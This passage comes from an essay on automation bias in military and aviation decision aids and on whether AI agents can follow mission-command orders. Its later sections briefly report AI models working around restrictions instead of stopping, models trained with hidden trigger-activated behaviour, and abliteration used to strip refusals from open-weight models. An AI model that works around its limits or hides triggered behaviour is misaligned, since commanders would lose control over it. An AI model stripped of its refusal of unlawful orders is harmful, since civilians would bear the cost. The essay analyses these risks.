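| 3 | Poor | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
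| 4 | Slightly faster, but on the side the storm was moving towards | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the first case, most pilots who sketched their own routes stayed further from the storm than the computer's route did. The difference between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.004). But both routes were sensible, so this case shows that the aid influenced pilots, not that it harmed their decisions.

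The aid clearly helped in the second case. Four sketching pilots went south because the storm looked smaller there, but headwinds on that route increased their fuel use by about 3% and added eight minutes. Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind map.

Layton and his colleagues designed the third case so that the computer would suggest a poor route. The flight was two minutes out of Cheyenne, bound for San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered along the way. Some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The automatic suggestion ran east, through a gap between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two might have merged, but the computer treated the forecast gap as certain. A route to the west was safer. Four pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route anyway, as did three with the request version and one who was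 sketching.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, states the result more strikingly, saying that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one, in groups of ten. If the designs made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time. The 1994 paper gives no significance test for this result and concludes that a design could "induce" 40% of pilots to choose badly, although one in ten chose the same route with no suggestion. There is strong evidence that suggestions influence people's choices, but the evidence that a bad one leads them into danger is only tentative.

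Still, the third case was a fairly easy test of the human safeguard, because the pilots had long experience of weather and could reason about an uncertain forecast, which the machine could not do. In a battle that is new to both the commander and the machine, the commander would have much less experience to draw on when correcting the machine.

### How an early suggestion changes the search

In the third case, the pilots in the automatic group explored more than the others, which does not fit with blind trust in the aid. Nine of the ten plotted routes on both sides of the storms, compared with five pilots in the sketching group and three in the request group (p < 0.022).

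The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and their comments show where several of them went wrong. These pilots noted the computer's eastern route, worked out a western one, and saw that the western route had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They rejected it for that reason alone and returned to the eastern route without asking what would happen there if the forecast was wrong. One of them said in the debriefing that he preferred the western route.

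The first case shows more clearly how the design affected people's thinking. A pilot drawing his own route reached a point north of the storm where he had to either turn towards the destination or keep going a little further. He zoomed in, saw how close the direct leg came to the storm, and began to wonder if the storm might move. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

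The groups opened much the same weather displays. In the first case, nine pilots in each group looked at the radar. But only half of the automatic group displayed the network of possible air routes, while all ten pilots in the sketching group did (p < 0.013). An early suggestion seems to somewhat change what people look at, but it has a larger effect on the questions they ask about it. This makes it harder to detect automation bias by logging which screens an officer opened.

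Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, extended the work to 27 dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. They concluded that a recommendation given early in a person's thinking can influence how the person assesses the situation, as well as how they compare solutions. A military tool that only proposes plans may therefore also affect how the commander reads the enemy. A commander who decides by recognition is probably open to the same effect, because the first plausible reading also suggests what to watch for next. Some designs hold back the machine's advice until the person has formed a view.

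Making people do all the work does not prevent poor decisions either. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route picked it himself, one leg at a time, without comparing east with west. Another flew around the storms entirely and burned 24% more fuel than the better western route required. Layton and colleagues had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they admit they did not realise that their first case would show this.

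### Aids that are usually right

People may be less prepared for an aid's mistakes when it is usually right. Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested this in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen people matched friendly units to enemy targets, using aids that were right either 60% or 80% of the time. Some aids only organised the information, while others recommended a choice. When the aid was right, people decided faster than they did by hand. When the 80% aids were wrong, recommendations reduced accuracy more than organised information did. At 60%, both kinds of aid reduced accuracy when they were wrong.

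A recommendation lets the user skip the raw data, which does harm when the recommendation is wrong. If the aid only organises the information, the user still has to make a choice. The exact effect sizes deserve little weight because there were only 18 participants, but the pattern matches what the pilots did.

Doubting the aid may not be enough protection. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers spotted conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it. When the automation was imperfect, their performance fell significantly, even though they felt more confident that they could manage without it. Conflicts the automation missed tended to do more harm than its false alarms, but this trend was marginal. If it holds in war, a commander should worry more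 about what an aid misses than about its unnecessary warnings.

Evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. Neither flying hours nor familiarity with computers predicted how well the pilots did, but Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) that knowledge of AI was related to how far people trusted it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then let them revise their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-trust it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

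These findings are compatible, because someone can know about storms without knowing how a model fails. The participants were members of the public, and officers may behave differently. But if the curve holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could lead sceptics to trust the machine too much.

In one experiment, doctors also did worse when their aid was wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a language model. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others.

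In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether a chatbot answered correctly. In their first experiment, people with the chatbot scored about 25 points higher than those working alone when it was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. On those figures, the chatbot improves the average score as long as it is right more than about 38% of the time. But a better average would be of little use to a commander if the wrong answers all came in the week the enemy changed its methods.

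### Rejecting good advice

The USS *Vincennes* disaster was partly a failure to use correct data from a machine. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's AEGIS system had correctly recorded the Iranian airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain, believing he was under attack, fired and killed all 290 people aboard the airliner. Under stress, people misread or misreported the data, and the correct figures had no effect on the decision. Nobody seems to have considered those figures and rejected them.

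People sometimes give up on a good aid because they have seen it make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), using forecasts of how well students would do. People who had watched a statistical model make its forecasts, errors included, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. If an aid mistakes a barn for a launcher, the staff who saw the error may therefore ignore the aid the next day, when it has found a real launcher.

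People who feel no hostility to a machine can also make worse decisions by ignoring its good advice. In a 2024 trial of 50 American doctors, Ethan Goh and colleagues found that those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, against 74% for those who could not. The model by itself scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Part of the gap probably comes from the prompts, which the researchers wrote carefully for the model while the doctors wrote their own, but some doctors also had a better answer available and did not use it.

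*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the widest survey of this evidence, pooling 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better.

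This suggests that a person should add the most in novel situations, where the machine is weakest. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested something close to that in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. People predicted reoffending and guessed professions from short biographies, with a model's help, in both familiar and out-of-distribution cases. The gap between the model alone and the model with a person was smaller on the unfamiliar cases, but people with the model's help did not reliably beat it there. Interactive explanations made the aid seem more useful without improving decisions much. The gap may have narrowed mainly because the model got worse, in which case people were no better at catching its mistakes than on familiar cases.

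The two lines of evidence therefore disagree about how much a person helps when conditions are new. The pooled results imply that a person helps if they are a better judge than the aid, but the pilots' third case and the reoffending study give little assurance that they will be. In the Air Force's 2025 planning trial, the situation was new to the operators and the best tool was far better than they were, so they would probably have made the plans worse by overruling it.

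### What a veto is worth

Simple arithmetic shows when a person's veto improves decisions. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the aid is right with probability *a*. The person wrongly rejects a share *f* of the right answers and catches a share *c* of the wrong ones. The veto helps only if

(1 − a) · c > a · f

so that the errors it removes outnumber those it adds. Take the aid from the earlier worked example and a commander who rejects one right answer in ten.

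| Setting | Aid alone | Commander catches half of its errors | Commander catches a fifth of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 94.1% | 87.6% | 85.9% |
| War | 77% | 80.8% | 73.9% |

In testing, this commander can only lower the score, because even catching every one of the aid's errors would leave it at 90.6%. In war, the same habits are worth keeping if the commander catches more than about a third of the errors. Officers would therefore learn from exercises built on familiar cases that overruling the aid is a mistake, which is true in those exercises but might be false in war.

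None of the pilots with the automatic version rejected the good suggestion in the second case, and six of ten rejected the bad one in the third. At those rates, a person would be a valuable check on the aid, although nine of the ten pilots who never saw a suggestion avoided the bad route.

The calculation weights all errors equally, but they are seldom equally serious. A commander may lose the battery by wrongly refusing to fire at an incoming missile, or kill a friendly crew by wrongly firing.

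### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Official British and US inquiries examined the part automation played.

The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. In findings published in 2004, the Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry concluded that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad. Engineers had based them on weapons found worldwide instead of those Iraq was likely to use. The aircraft's identification equipment did not answer the battery's signal, probably because of a fault. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew had little access to the wider air picture.

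The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

The crew checked the system's classification rather than simply obeying it, but that check failed too because the Tornado did not identify itself. Waiting would also have been risky if the missile had been real. The second shootdown followed a different misclassification, in which the system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

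A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the system's software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had in mind, but in the Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very accurate classifier produces a worrying share of false alarms. If it mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false alarms, compared with nine real ones. Nearly a third of the alarms would then be false. This is only an illustration, because not every sortie passed near a Patriot. But an operator whose exercises had consisted mostly of enemy attacks would have had no way to learn how much to doubt an alarm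 in these conditions. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new displays and training.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and Iranian state media reported 168.

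The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. The US government has not directly accepted responsibility, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released the results of its own investigation.

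The US has therefore published no finding on the part AI played. The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), these people said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then listed it among its recommended targets. They also said that some staff at US Central Command had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

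If the account is right, the first error was an outdated record, not a faulty inference by the model. Amnesty International notes that the school building was once part of the Guard's compound, so the label may once have been correct. A planner using the same outdated record on paper could have put the building on the list too. The AI may have made things worse by letting the old label through faster and with less scrutiny, since Maven reportedly cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes.

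Staffing had also changed at the same time. Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts. The public evidence therefore can't show how much of the failure was automation bias, because a commander would have approved the same strike whether he trusted Maven too much or had nobody left to check its list.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI can speed up these errors if it merely copies how people already work. He also thinks checking results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

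Targets can be checked even when strikes happen quickly. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Spending ten more minutes on each would have taken about 167 hours of work, or seven people working around the clock, and an hour on each would have taken 42 people. Planners could have done much of that work before the war started. The extra time would have helped only if reviewers looked at something other than the old record, such as recent imagery.

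### Whether people who rarely decide can still judge

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a lasting problem with using people as a safeguard for automation. Automation takes over the easy work and leaves people the cases it cannot handle, but people had kept up the skill they need for those cases by doing the easy work.

Pilots' skills do not all fade at the same rate. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, turning off more and more of the automation. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that went with it, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and working out which instrument had failed. Judging a battlefield situation is much more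 like these thinking tasks than like controlling the aircraft.

Skill may also decline faster than people expect. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% a few months after. This was not a randomised trial, so changes in workload or in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. However, the doctors were experienced and had done the task thousands of times.

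No comparable study has followed commanders, so we can only infer how far this applies to them. Suppose an officer would once have assessed 500 reports of enemy activity in a posting, and an aid now handles all but ten. Those ten may be the most instructive, but the officer misses the other 490, which would have shown what normal activity looks like. Pounds and Fallesen's interviews suggested that people who know a type of problem are better able to notice how a new case differs from it.

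The loss of skill may matter less in a novel battle, where some of the old skill is out of date. Israeli officers in 1973 had plenty of practice, and part of it misled them. AI could also give officers more practice than before, by generating hundreds of varied problems for them to solve without help. Armies may not use it that way, because practising without the aid takes up time that the aid was supposed to save.

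The Polish decline came to light only because clinics routinely record how often their doctors find growths. An army that never scores its officers' unaided assessments could lose as much skill and not find out until the aid was wrong in battle.

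## Can an AI system be given a mission order as a subordinate officer can?

Much of any battle happens out of commanders' sight, so they relied on decisions they could not check long before AI. Western armies deal with this through mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. Some officers now want to direct AI agents the same way. Current models can often work out a sensible action from a short statement of purpose. They are less reliable at telling which parts of an order they may depart from, and they cannot share responsibility for the result. But human subordinates also fall well short of the doctrine, so a fair comparison has to start with how they perform in practice.

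### From Jena to the current manuals

After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers began to rethink how to command large armies spread over long distances. They came to believe that an officer on the spot often understood a battle better than the general staff. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, wanted orders to contain only the objective and the most essential instructions, because he expected no detailed plan to last beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. In 1888 the German army wrote his ideas into its regulations. This method is called *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics".

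The US Army sets out its own version of mission command in *Mission Command* (2019). *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) still treated this manual as current doctrine last December. The manual has seven principles. Commanders and subordinates need competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the situation. The commander's intent states the operation's purpose and desired end state, briefly enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. Mission orders state the result to achieve and leave the method to the subordinate. Subordinates use disciplined initiative to pursue the intent when the plan fails, and everyone accepts some risk.

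Ulysses Grant gave William Sherman an order of this kind in April 1864, during the American Civil War. He told Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources as far inland as he could reach. Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman but asked to see it. In his reply, Sherman explained how he would keep that army too busy to send troops against Grant, which showed that he understood why Grant wanted the attack.

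The US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* (1997) treats a mission order as a contract. The senior gives support and guidance without dictating the junior's actions, and the junior acts in line with the senior's intent. Boyd described the German method in the same terms. British doctrine likewise centers on telling subordinates what to achieve and why.

NATO's definition of mission command combines centralised intent with decentralised execution. Some writers shorten this to "centralised planning and decentralised execution", which *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* criticises for emptying the idea of content. Even in Russia's much more directive system, somebody at the front carries out the plan. Under mission command, the subordinate also does the planning. A machine that executes a fixed plan by itself is therefore autonomous, but it has not received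 a mission order in this sense.

### When the order no longer fits

Suppose a brigade commander orders a battalion to seize a bridge by dawn so that the division behind it can cross by noon and cut the enemy's supply road. The enemy blows up the bridge at four in the morning. A patrol reports a usable ford three kilometres north, in a neighbouring battalion's area.

Under the US manual, the battalion commander should follow the order until it no longer suits the situation, as is now the case. The commander then asks whether taking the ford would serve the brigade commander's intent, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the rest of the operation. If there is time, the battalion reports the new situation and proposes taking the ford, so that the brigade can warn neighbouring units and move its artillery. If the radio isn't working or the enemy is about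 to reach the ford, the battalion commander must act and report later. An officer who can't decide whether to ask or act should act, provided the action stays within the intent.

The manual requires subordinates to use their initiative when orders no longer apply, so an officer who waits by a ruined bridge for instructions has failed in that duty. But some parts of an order are harder to set aside than others.

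| Part of the order | In the bridge example | When it no longer fits |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Seize the bridge by dawn | Replace it with another way to serve the purpose |
| Coordination | Stay out of the neighbouring battalion's area | Warn the neighbours if possible, and weigh the risk of colliding with them |
| Legal limit | Do not fire on the clinic beside the ford | Keep to it |
| Intent | Get the division across to cut the supply road | Tell the higher commander that the purpose may be out of date |

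The last row is the hardest case, and the doctrine offers less help with it. Intent guides a subordinate whose plan has failed, but a commander writes it before the battle, based on expectations that may prove wrong. If the enemy has stopped using the supply road, a subordinate who uses initiative to take the ford is pursuing a goal that no longer matters.

The US manual illustrates initiative with the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when high winds scattered some 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy forces they found, cut communications and blocked roads. The defenders thought they faced a much larger force, ten times larger in the most exaggerated reports. The paratroopers could no longer follow their plan, but they still knew roughly what they were there to do. Like most examples in manuals, this one is a success, so it can't show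 how often scattered soldiers acting on their own achieve nothing.

### Dayan's brigades in 1956

In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, mission orders gave brigades great freedom but left Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, almost no way to influence the battle once it began. Dayan recalled that he could show a unit commander the Suez Canal on a map, name the axis of advance, and tell him to be there in 48 hours. The commander was to report progress but not to ask for more men, weapons or vehicles.

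The brigades did not coordinate their movements. Once, a brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan later wrote that with so much improvisation and no strong controlling hand, "our capacity for misadventure" was limitless.

Dayan's orders contained a goal and a deadline, but little about when one brigade should help another. To avoid this problem, the US manual advises commanders to vary how much control they keep. Air assaults and river crossings need many units to act at set times, so commanders control them closely. They control a pursuit less closely because it needs less coordination and a subordinate who waits for permission may lose the chance to act.

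### Shattuck's test of four battalions

Commanders also have trouble writing down what they want. Klein collected 97 US Army statements of intent, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander, proud of how closely he followed the doctrine, wrote a long statement that mostly told each unit how to fight. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify a mission, he answered that if the battalion got this one thing wrong, another task force would not get through. His spoken answer was the better statement of intent because it explained why the task mattered.

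In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught behavioural science at West Point, tested whether subordinates act on intent when something unexpected happens. He recruited four active-duty battalions (two tank, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry). Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff spent a week writing a battalion order, which included a statement of intent. The battalion's four company commanders then spent a week writing their own orders and briefed him on them. The company commanders thought the exercise was only practice in preparing orders, but the battalion commanders knew it concerned intent.

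Researchers then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their task but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they finished their task easily and had to decide what to do next. In both cases, the statement of intent contained enough information to guide them. Each battalion commander described how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders then gave their responses, and the battalion commander judged whether they matched what he had expected.

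Sixteen company commanders, with two reports each, produced 32 episodes. The battalion commanders saw a match in 17 of them (53%). Shattuck thought six of those were not matches, which left 11 (34%).

| Result | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Matched, with a correct reading of the situation | 11 |
| Matched by coincidence, after the company commander misread the information | 3 |
| Judged a match, although the two responses differed substantially | 3 |
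| Did not match | 15 |

The company commanders who matched began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion's order and its intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours before moving. Those who did not match generally did not mention the intent.

The mismatches had several other causes. One officer decided to move his company when there was not enough time, and the enemy would have caught it from the flank. A few would not act until they had more information. Some received reports about the enemy but did not consider them when assessing the battle. Others kept to their assigned mission while a nearby crisis threatened the battalion's purpose. In some cases the two commanders disagreed about the meaning of a doctrinal term such as "delay".

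The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer showed no sign of doing better. This is some evidence against the doctrine's view that working together builds a shared understanding, although with 16 officers only a large effect would have been detectable.

The sample is too small to give a reliable rate for the Army as a whole. If the 32 episodes were independent, the plausible range would be about 36% to 69% on the looser count and 20% to 52% on the stricter one. But each officer supplied two episodes and each battalion eight, so the episodes were not independent and the real ranges are wider.

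The stricter count may be too strict, because Shattuck removed three episodes in which the company commander did something different but the battalion commander thought he was "thinking along the right lines". Mission command is supposed to allow such differences. Restoring those episodes raises the count to 14 of 32, or 44%. A match also doesn't guarantee sound judgment, since the battalion commander's own answer may have been the worse one.

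Even so, more than half of the responses missed the intent by that middle count, and the conditions were fairly easy. The officers had two weeks to prepare, they were not under fire, and the intent was still valid. A machine that misread its commander's intent half the time would therefore be a bad subordinate, but perhaps no worse than many human officers.

### The case for commanding machines

Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026) that the US military should direct its AI agents by mission command, as he has directed his own since 2023. He describes running dozens of agents on graphics cards and small computers in his basement. They look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it before resellers can, and they keep working when he is unreachable.

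His main reason is that enemies will cut communications. An agent that depends on continuous detailed instructions becomes useless when the link fails, while one that has been given the mission's purpose can continue. He adds that military orders already contain much of what an agent needs, such as conditions for aborting, limits on risk and thresholds for escalation. Treating agents as subordinates would also force the department to decide who commands each one and who is accountable for it.

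Nichols proposes year-long pilots in which about half a dozen officers each lead a unit of ten people, with agents doing everything else. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations. He would not let agents use physical force.

Nichols's basement example is weak evidence for this, as he largely admits. An agent buying a graphics card can compare clear prices and soon learns whether the purchase went through, and its mistakes cost Nichols money. It faces competitors, but none tries to make it misunderstand him. He also describes mission command in the narrower sense of centralised planning with decentralised execution, but agents that develop their own missions have more freedom than that phrase implies.

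In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that AI will completely control the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that any country that keeps people in the loop, or even has them supervise from outside it, will lose. He expects commander's intent and military education to become decisive, presumably because officers who cannot intervene in a battle can contribute only what they decide beforehand.

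Lacey makes this conditional on AI that equals or exceeds people at every cognitive task, which he expects by 2035 at the latest, and he assumes such systems remain aligned with their makers' aims. His evidence for the value of speed includes Maven's part in the strikes on Iran. As far as is publicly known, people approved those strikes, so they hardly show a force losing because it kept people involved. If Lacey is right about speed, though, the quality of the original order matters more, because nobody will have time to correct a misunderstanding.

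### Reading the purpose behind the words

A subordinate has to understand more than an order states. Boyd thought German command depended on what officers could leave unsaid because they shared training and experience. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, argue that a soldier could express intent to a machine, such as a swarm of drones, if the two shared enough reference points. The soldier would state the objective, the wider purpose and any limits, and the machine could reply with an estimate of whether its forces were adequate. Officers now acquire these reference points through map exercises and wargames, and Jensen and Kwon want the Army to collect them as data for machines.

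Language models already have much of the public knowledge that a mission order relies on. A model trained on military manuals would probably know the official meaning of "delay" better than some of the company commanders Shattuck studied. It would be less likely to know that a particular colonel uses the word loosely, or that his remark at last week's rehearsal changed the priority. A staff can write such things down for the model, but officers often don't notice what they have left out until somebody misunderstands them.

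The Air Force's 2025 planning trial is less helpful here than it seems, because engineers had reworked the briefing for the winning tool and may have done some of the interpreting of the commander's intent themselves.

This is probably the condition that current models come closest to meeting. They can turn a sentence stating the purpose into a plausible plan, which many of the officers in Shattuck's study failed to do when surprised. The remaining doubt is about local and unstated knowledge, which new human subordinates also struggle with.

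### Departing from the letter

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the department to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, so that it adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Nichols reads a lot into the word "respect", arguing that it requires the discretion to follow or break a rule, which subordinates have and tools lack.

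The administration probably meant something simpler. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls for fielded systems to be steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. A system that never departed from its orders could meet that requirement. But Nichols is right that it could not carry out a mission order, because it would keep trying to seize a bridge that no longer exists.

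Giving an AI system a mission order is difficult because a good subordinate departs from some instructions and keeps to others. An officer who takes the ford instead of the bridge replaces a task, but one who fires on the clinic because it overlooks the ford breaks a limit, even if the division gets across sooner. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites and had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. In a battle, a system with that habit would show initiative but lack the discipline to keep within its limits.

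Several of Shattuck's officers made the opposite mistake and stuck to their task when they should have dropped it. A model that developers reward for stopping at every obstacle may also stick to its task at the ruined bridge. An order could help by marking which instructions are tasks and which are limits, but the coordination row in the table is hard to label this way, because whether to enter the neighbouring battalion's area depends on how urgent the crossing is and whether the neighbours are about to shell the ford.

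Subordinates must also disobey unlawful orders. Nichols uses a method called abliteration to suppress refusals in open-weight models, whose developers publish their trained parameters. His reason is understandable, since vendors build in refusals to protect themselves or to satisfy foreign governments, and a model that declines ordinary military work is of little use to an army. But he concedes that the method is imprecise. It might remove a model's refusal to shell a hospital along with its refusal to discuss artillery. He would train military models on the law of war and have officials certify them before use. The certification tests would need to include unlawful orders, some of which should look routine.

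### Asking before acting

Under mission command, subordinates can ask what their commander means instead of guessing. The U.S. Army wants commanders to give their intent face to face where possible, so that subordinates can question it on the spot. Subordinates then brief their plans back, as Sherman did by letter, and, if time allows, report what they intend to do before acting.

The models in WARBENCH seldom asked for clarification, but this weakness should be fairly easy to reduce, because software can require an agent to restate the intent, list its assumptions and name the facts that would change its plan before it receives any authority.

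An AI agent could brief back more thoroughly than an officer. A company commander might have time to discuss five things that could go wrong, while an agent could describe its response to 50 in a few minutes. If its commander took a minute to review each response, correcting the misunderstandings would take under an hour. But the staff must think of the 50 problems first. Good responses to all of them would show that the agent can apply the commander's intent in situations the staff imagined, but it may still misread the one that occurs.

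The agent also cannot ask questions when the enemy jams the link, which is the case Nichols cares about most. It then has to judge for itself how urgent the situation is. An officer who acts without asking can explain the choice afterwards to someone who knows what such moments are like. An agent can give an explanation too, but the commander will have less reason to believe that it describes what drove the decision.

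### Trust in a subordinate with an uneven record

According to the US manual, people build trust slowly, through shared training, hardship and example. Practice has often fallen short of this. Before the 2019 edition appeared, General Townsend said in an article on a Department of War website that many in the Army found mission command "confusing or insincere", and that some of them saw a wide gap between what should happen and what did.

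Trust in a machine needs a different basis from trust in an officer. Air University's *Mission Command* summarises a 2021 paper by Capt. Nathanial Catt that defines trust in a machine as the belief that it will help achieve the commander's intent in risky situations. This definition is sensible because it ties trust to the purpose instead of to general accuracy. *From the Editor in Chief*, an introduction to an issue of a US Army War College journal, similarly argues that armies should care less about a model's reliability alone and more about how well it fits the thinking of the human team.

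Nichols would build trust by testing agents on the tasks of a particular mission and then watching how they perform when cut off. He prefers this to general measures of ability because agents' results vary so much from task to task. In tests by the evaluation group METR, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but it failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older could do.

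People's abilities are uneven too, but in ways that other people have learned to expect. A commander who has seen a captain run a complicated river crossing can assume that the captain will read a simple map correctly. A model that succeeds at a hard task may still fail at an easier one, so the commander needs evidence about each kind of task, and there may be none for a novel situation.

The record also expires when the model changes, and under the department's 30-day target for adopting new models, a staff might get a different model every few months under the same name. Nichols is right that officials should retest a model whenever it is retrained, but the shared experience still starts over. Some flaws would not appear in the record at all. Anthropic has trained experimental models with hidden behaviour that survived safety training and appeared only in response to a trigger.

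Copies of one model can also fail together. If four company commanders face the same surprise and each independently has a 53% chance of matching the intent, which is Shattuck's looser match rate, all four will miss it about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Four identical agents with that match rate, the same order and the same report would all miss it 47% of the time. The average success rate is the same, because the agents would also all match the intent 53% of the time, compared with 8% for the human commanders. Real agents would vary somewhat, and real officers share some habits. But a human battalion usually has at least one company acting as intended, and its commander can build on that.

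An AI agent does have one advantage in this part of mission command. Officers hold back partly because they fear that a superior will punish an honest mistake, and many paragraphs in the manual are about the need for commanders to reassure them. An agent has no career to protect, so if it is too cautious, the cause lies in its training or instructions, which its developers can try to change.

### Who answers for the result

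Under U.S. Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. The brigade commander remains responsible if the battalion takes the wrong ford. The battalion commander is also accountable for how he used his authority, so both commanders have a reason to think carefully about the decision.

When an agent takes the battalion commander's place, there is no longer a second person to hold answerable. Nichols points out that answerability does not pass down through the agents with the orders. The army can withdraw or retrain an agent but cannot punish it, and the agent has no guilty mind for a court to examine. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* makes a similar objection, that a fallible robot, unlike a fallible commander, cannot be convicted. The paper holds that citizens are entitled to have somebody answer for what the state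 does to them, even if a machine might break the law less often than people do.

An agent that cannot be punished may still understand an order and act on it well. Fear of punishment may improve some officers' decisions, but it may paralyse others. The problem is whether the human commander can carry the whole responsibility. Nichols would have the commander own every risk and would keep a record of orders, agent taskings and human interventions. He also expects agents to create further agents and give them tasks that no human wrote. If ten people oversee agents that issue 5,000 taskings a day, each person would have to review 500, or about one a minute for more than eight hours. A commander might therefore accept responsibility for all of these taskings after reading very few of them.

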